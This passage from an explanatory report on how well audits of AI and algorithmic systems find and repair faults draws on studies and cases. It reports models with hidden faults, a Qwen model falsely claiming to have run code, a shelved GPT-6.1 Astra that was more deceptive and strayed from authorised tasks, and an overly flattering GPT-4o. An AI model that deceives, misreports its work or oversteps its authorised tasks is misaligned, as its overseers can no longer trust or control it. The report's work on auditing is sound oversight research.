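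Auditors who are allowed to train a model may find faults that they can't find by questioning it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), ten prompting methods failed to separate five models with hidden faults from five without them. The researchers then trained each model on examples that openly showed the fault, changing only a small part of the model. Models that already had the fault learned it faster. The auditor has to guess what the fault might be, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The researchers haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

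The access the bank needs depends on the fault it suspects. To measure wrong fees, it needs more conversations and correct answers to check them against. If it wanted to know whether its supplier had hidden something in the model, more conversations might not help at all.

### Whether another audit finds more

Repeated audits depend on later rounds finding what earlier ones missed. Shenoy and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this, because three to six people separately audited each research record. A single audit scored 21.9% on average for identifying the 33 planted flaws, with half marks for a partial diagnosis. Taking the best results from two audits raised the score to 33.9%, and taking the best from all the audits of each record raised it to 47.0%.

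If every flaw were equally easy to find and auditors found flaws independently, those figures would be about 39% for two audits and 66% for all of them. The real gains were smaller because some flaws were hard for everyone to find. Sixteen of the 33 were not even partially identified by any auditor. The mean-delay formula in the scheduling section also assumes independence, so it will underestimate the delay for flaws like these.

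Using different kinds of auditor helped, as GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model, fully identified two flaws that no human had identified even partially. The strongest AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32% of the flaws, compared with 17% for humans, although it couldn't run experiments. With only ten experiments, this advantage over humans is likely but not certain. The pooled scores are also realistic only if someone can recognise the right diagnosis among several wrong ones, which may be difficult in practice.

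These were separate audits of an unchanged record, and a programme that sends the same team back with the same questions would probably gain less. The bank should rotate some of its auditors and some of its questions. It can also measure its detection rate by planting faults in the test copy, such as an expired fee that appears only in Polish, without telling the auditors. If they find eight of ten planted faults one year and three of ten equally difficult ones the next, the programme has probably become worse.

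Planted faults may not resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training can leave traces that make planted behaviour unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also notes that it is unclear whether tools that help in these exercises would help with naturally occurring behaviour. It is a little reassuring that Kane and colleagues' method also picked out a fault nobody had planted, a Qwen model's tendency to claim it had run code when it hadn't. When the researchers trained 5% of the adjustable weights, this behaviour reached 64% of the level it reached with full training, while two comparison behaviours stayed at zero.

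Audits of real products do find faults. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public systems, of which 21 focused on discrimination and 29 on distortion, such as search engines favouring certain news outlets. But nobody knows how many faults those audits missed, and the review covered what they found rather than how the companies responded.

### From a finding to a repair

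The best-known evidence on what companies do after an audit concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018, *Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru, reported that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. A 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini, *Actionable Auditing*, tested new versions of the three products on the same photographs and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named.

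| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved substantially, while Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates close to those the named companies started with. Publicly criticizing companies by name probably helped. However, the researchers didn't choose the companies at random, and they had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so they couldn't tell whether those products had also been improving.

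The second audit used the same photographs as the first. As with the bank's retests, fully testing the repair would require new cases. Error rates also don't measure harm, which depends on who uses the software and for what. A more accurate product could do more damage if someone used it for unlawful surveillance.

*Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 paper on third-party audits, credits such audits with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, and recalls or radical redesigns of algorithms. These examples show that audits can lead to action, but not how often they do.

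Internal audits can stop a faulty model before release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters cites OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

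The first three links held in this case: the tests found a problem, they found it before the public release, and OpenAI acted on it. Findings don't always change the decision, though. In April 2025, OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts. Nobody can say how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done, because the public never used it. Successes like this usually stay private, and this one became known partly because OpenAI had planned a release date.

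### Yearly audits and faults that last

If audits lead to lasting repairs, the same finding shouldn't appear year after year. The EU's Digital Services Act should provide a good test, because it requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. If the auditors find a breach, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow their recommendations or why it won't. Platforms must also publish the audit reports, and the first large batch appeared in late 2024.

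A repeated finding in such reports would suggest that the platform hadn't acted or that its fix had failed. A finding that disappears is harder to interpret, because the auditors may have changed their tests. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Srba (2026) examined reports under the Act and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. Until auditors run comparable tests each year, a drop in findings won't be good evidence that platforms are safer.

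Outsiders can check some of the results. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which audits advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, says that audits with simulated or recruited users can independently validate the official reports, but that they may be hard to reproduce and their results can quickly go out of date. For example, a platform could change its recommendations soon after the researchers finish. Official auditors have the advantage of being able to request internal records, but this helps only if they know how to use them.

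A fault can also last because nobody runs the right audit. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used an algorithm to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming the higher grant for those living away from their parents. It considered a student's age, type of education and distance from the parental home. Using these factors together led to disproportionate investigation of students with a migration background, even though ethnicity was not one of them. Journalists reported the pattern in 2023, and later audits confirmed that the algorithm had discriminated indirectly.

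The case strongly supports auditing early, but it doesn't prove that yearly audits would have caught the problem. Like the hospital algorithm that excluded race, the Dutch algorithm would have passed any audit that only looked for ethnicity among its inputs. Finding the fault required comparing the selected students with the whole student population and obtaining data on their backgrounds from another source.

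### Whether harm falls

There seems to be no randomised trial of whether auditing AI systems reduces harm to their users. The nearest useful comparison comes from workplace safety. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in hazardous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by Levine, Toffel and Johnson, compares 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

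Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. Because workplaces were selected for inspection at random, the companies' own attitudes to safety are unlikely to explain these reductions.

This result reflects the combined effect of every step from the inspector's visit to the number of injured workers. It can't show which step mattered most, and some of the improvement may have come from managers becoming more careful in general. The effect was also modest, since over 90% of the expected injuries still happened.

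Applying the figure to AI is risky for several reasons. The inspectors could fine an employer and order it to remove a hazard, whereas an internal auditor at the bank can only report to someone who can. An injured worker usually knows about the injury and can claim compensation, which leaves a record, but a customer who pays an unnecessary fee may never find out. An AI system can also acquire a new fault with the next update, whereas a missing machine guard stays missing until someone replaces it. On the other hand, the bank can check thousands of stored conversations, while a safety inspector can't replay past accidents.

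The Gujarat trial of pollution auditors also found a benefit outside AI, and again the auditors were backed by a regulator with enforcement powers. Both trials suggest that inspection can reduce harm when someone can enforce the findings. They offer much less support for voluntary audits whose results a company can ignore.

A similar trial of AI audits would be possible. A regulator could list several hundred systems, choose a random half to be audited this year and leave the rest until next year. People who didn't know which systems had been audited would then grade random samples of answers from both halves. A single bank has too few AI systems for this, because differences between the systems would hide an effect as small as 9%. A supplier whose model runs in hundreds of companies' assistants might be able to run such a trial.

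### The case that audits give false assurance

Some critics argue that audits can themselves be harmful. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* says that a completed audit creates "a false sense of resolution", that managers can point to it as proof of their diligence, and that the people affected have little recourse. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* adds that "audit" has no settled meaning for algorithms. A law might use the word for a company's self-assessment or for a rigorous review by independent experts, and the public can easily mistake the first for the second.

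An invented example shows how an audit could increase harm. Suppose the bank's assistant gives wrong answers in 1% of its 200,000 monthly conversations, and customers catch half of them by checking the fee schedule. That leaves 1,000 uncaught errors a month. An audit then leads to repairs that cut the failure rate to 0.8%, but the bank advertises the assistant as "independently audited", so customers check less often and catch only a quarter of the errors. Uncaught errors rise to 1,200 a month.

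The most detailed evidence of misleading audits comes from tests of software that analyses DNA in criminal cases. A crime scene sample may contain DNA from several people, and the software estimates how strongly the sample supports the claim that a suspect was one of them. US laboratories test the software before they use it, and a 2020 standard called ASB 018 sets out what those tests must cover. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treated five test reports published by four laboratories as audits and compared them with the standard.

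All five reports could be read as complying with the standard, but none used the failures it observed to limit the kinds of DNA sample the laboratory would analyse, which was one of the standard's main aims. One report described false matches as "not a failure" of the software. Another found that the software wrongly excluded up to 16% of true contributors in some tests and concluded that it had performed as expected, without having defined the expected performance beforehand.

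Some reports also relied on people to catch errors without testing whether they could. In New York City's 2021 tests, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, an error that can change the software's result. The report still said that trained analysts would recognise and correct certain other errors. The bank's test plan includes planted errors to test whether people catch them.

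Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the wording of the standard. The standard requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, so they can comply by doing very little. It also doesn't require them to record which samples they intend to analyse. Even so, at least one federal court has treated compliance with such standards as a reason to admit the software's results as evidence.

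Three of the study's reports predate the standard and only one claims to follow it, so the researchers tested what the standard would allow, reading each requirement as leniently as possible. They found only five public reports, though around a hundred probably exist, and they didn't try to count wrongful convictions. Two of the researchers frequently testify as experts in cases involving this kind of evidence. Despite these limits, the study shows convincingly that an audit can meet a standard without answering the question the standard was written to settle.

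One reply is that critics expect audits to do work that belongs to others. Diakopoulos argues that audits produce information without guaranteeing accountability, and that courts, regulators, journalists and citizens must work to understand and use that information. The DNA cases give this reply some support, because judges enforced a limit that laboratories' tests had set. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, they excluded the software's results because the samples were outside the range in which those tests had shown that it worked.

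This reply is much weaker when the audit report contains nothing that a judge or regulator could use, for example because the laboratory never set a limit that a court could enforce. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend stricter standards that specify who must do each part of the work, the minimum tests, and the intermediate steps, such as defining acceptable performance before testing begins. They also want people other than the standards' users, including defence lawyers, to help write them, because laboratories have an interest in keeping the wording flexible.

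At the bank, a report that says "the assistant passed" could be misunderstood in the same way as the DNA reports. A more useful report would say that the assistant met the 1% tolerance for English questions about fees between January and March, that it failed for Polish, and that Polish customers must speak to an adviser until the repair passes a retest. The product team would then know what it is not allowed to do, and a customer's lawyer could later check whether the team had complied.
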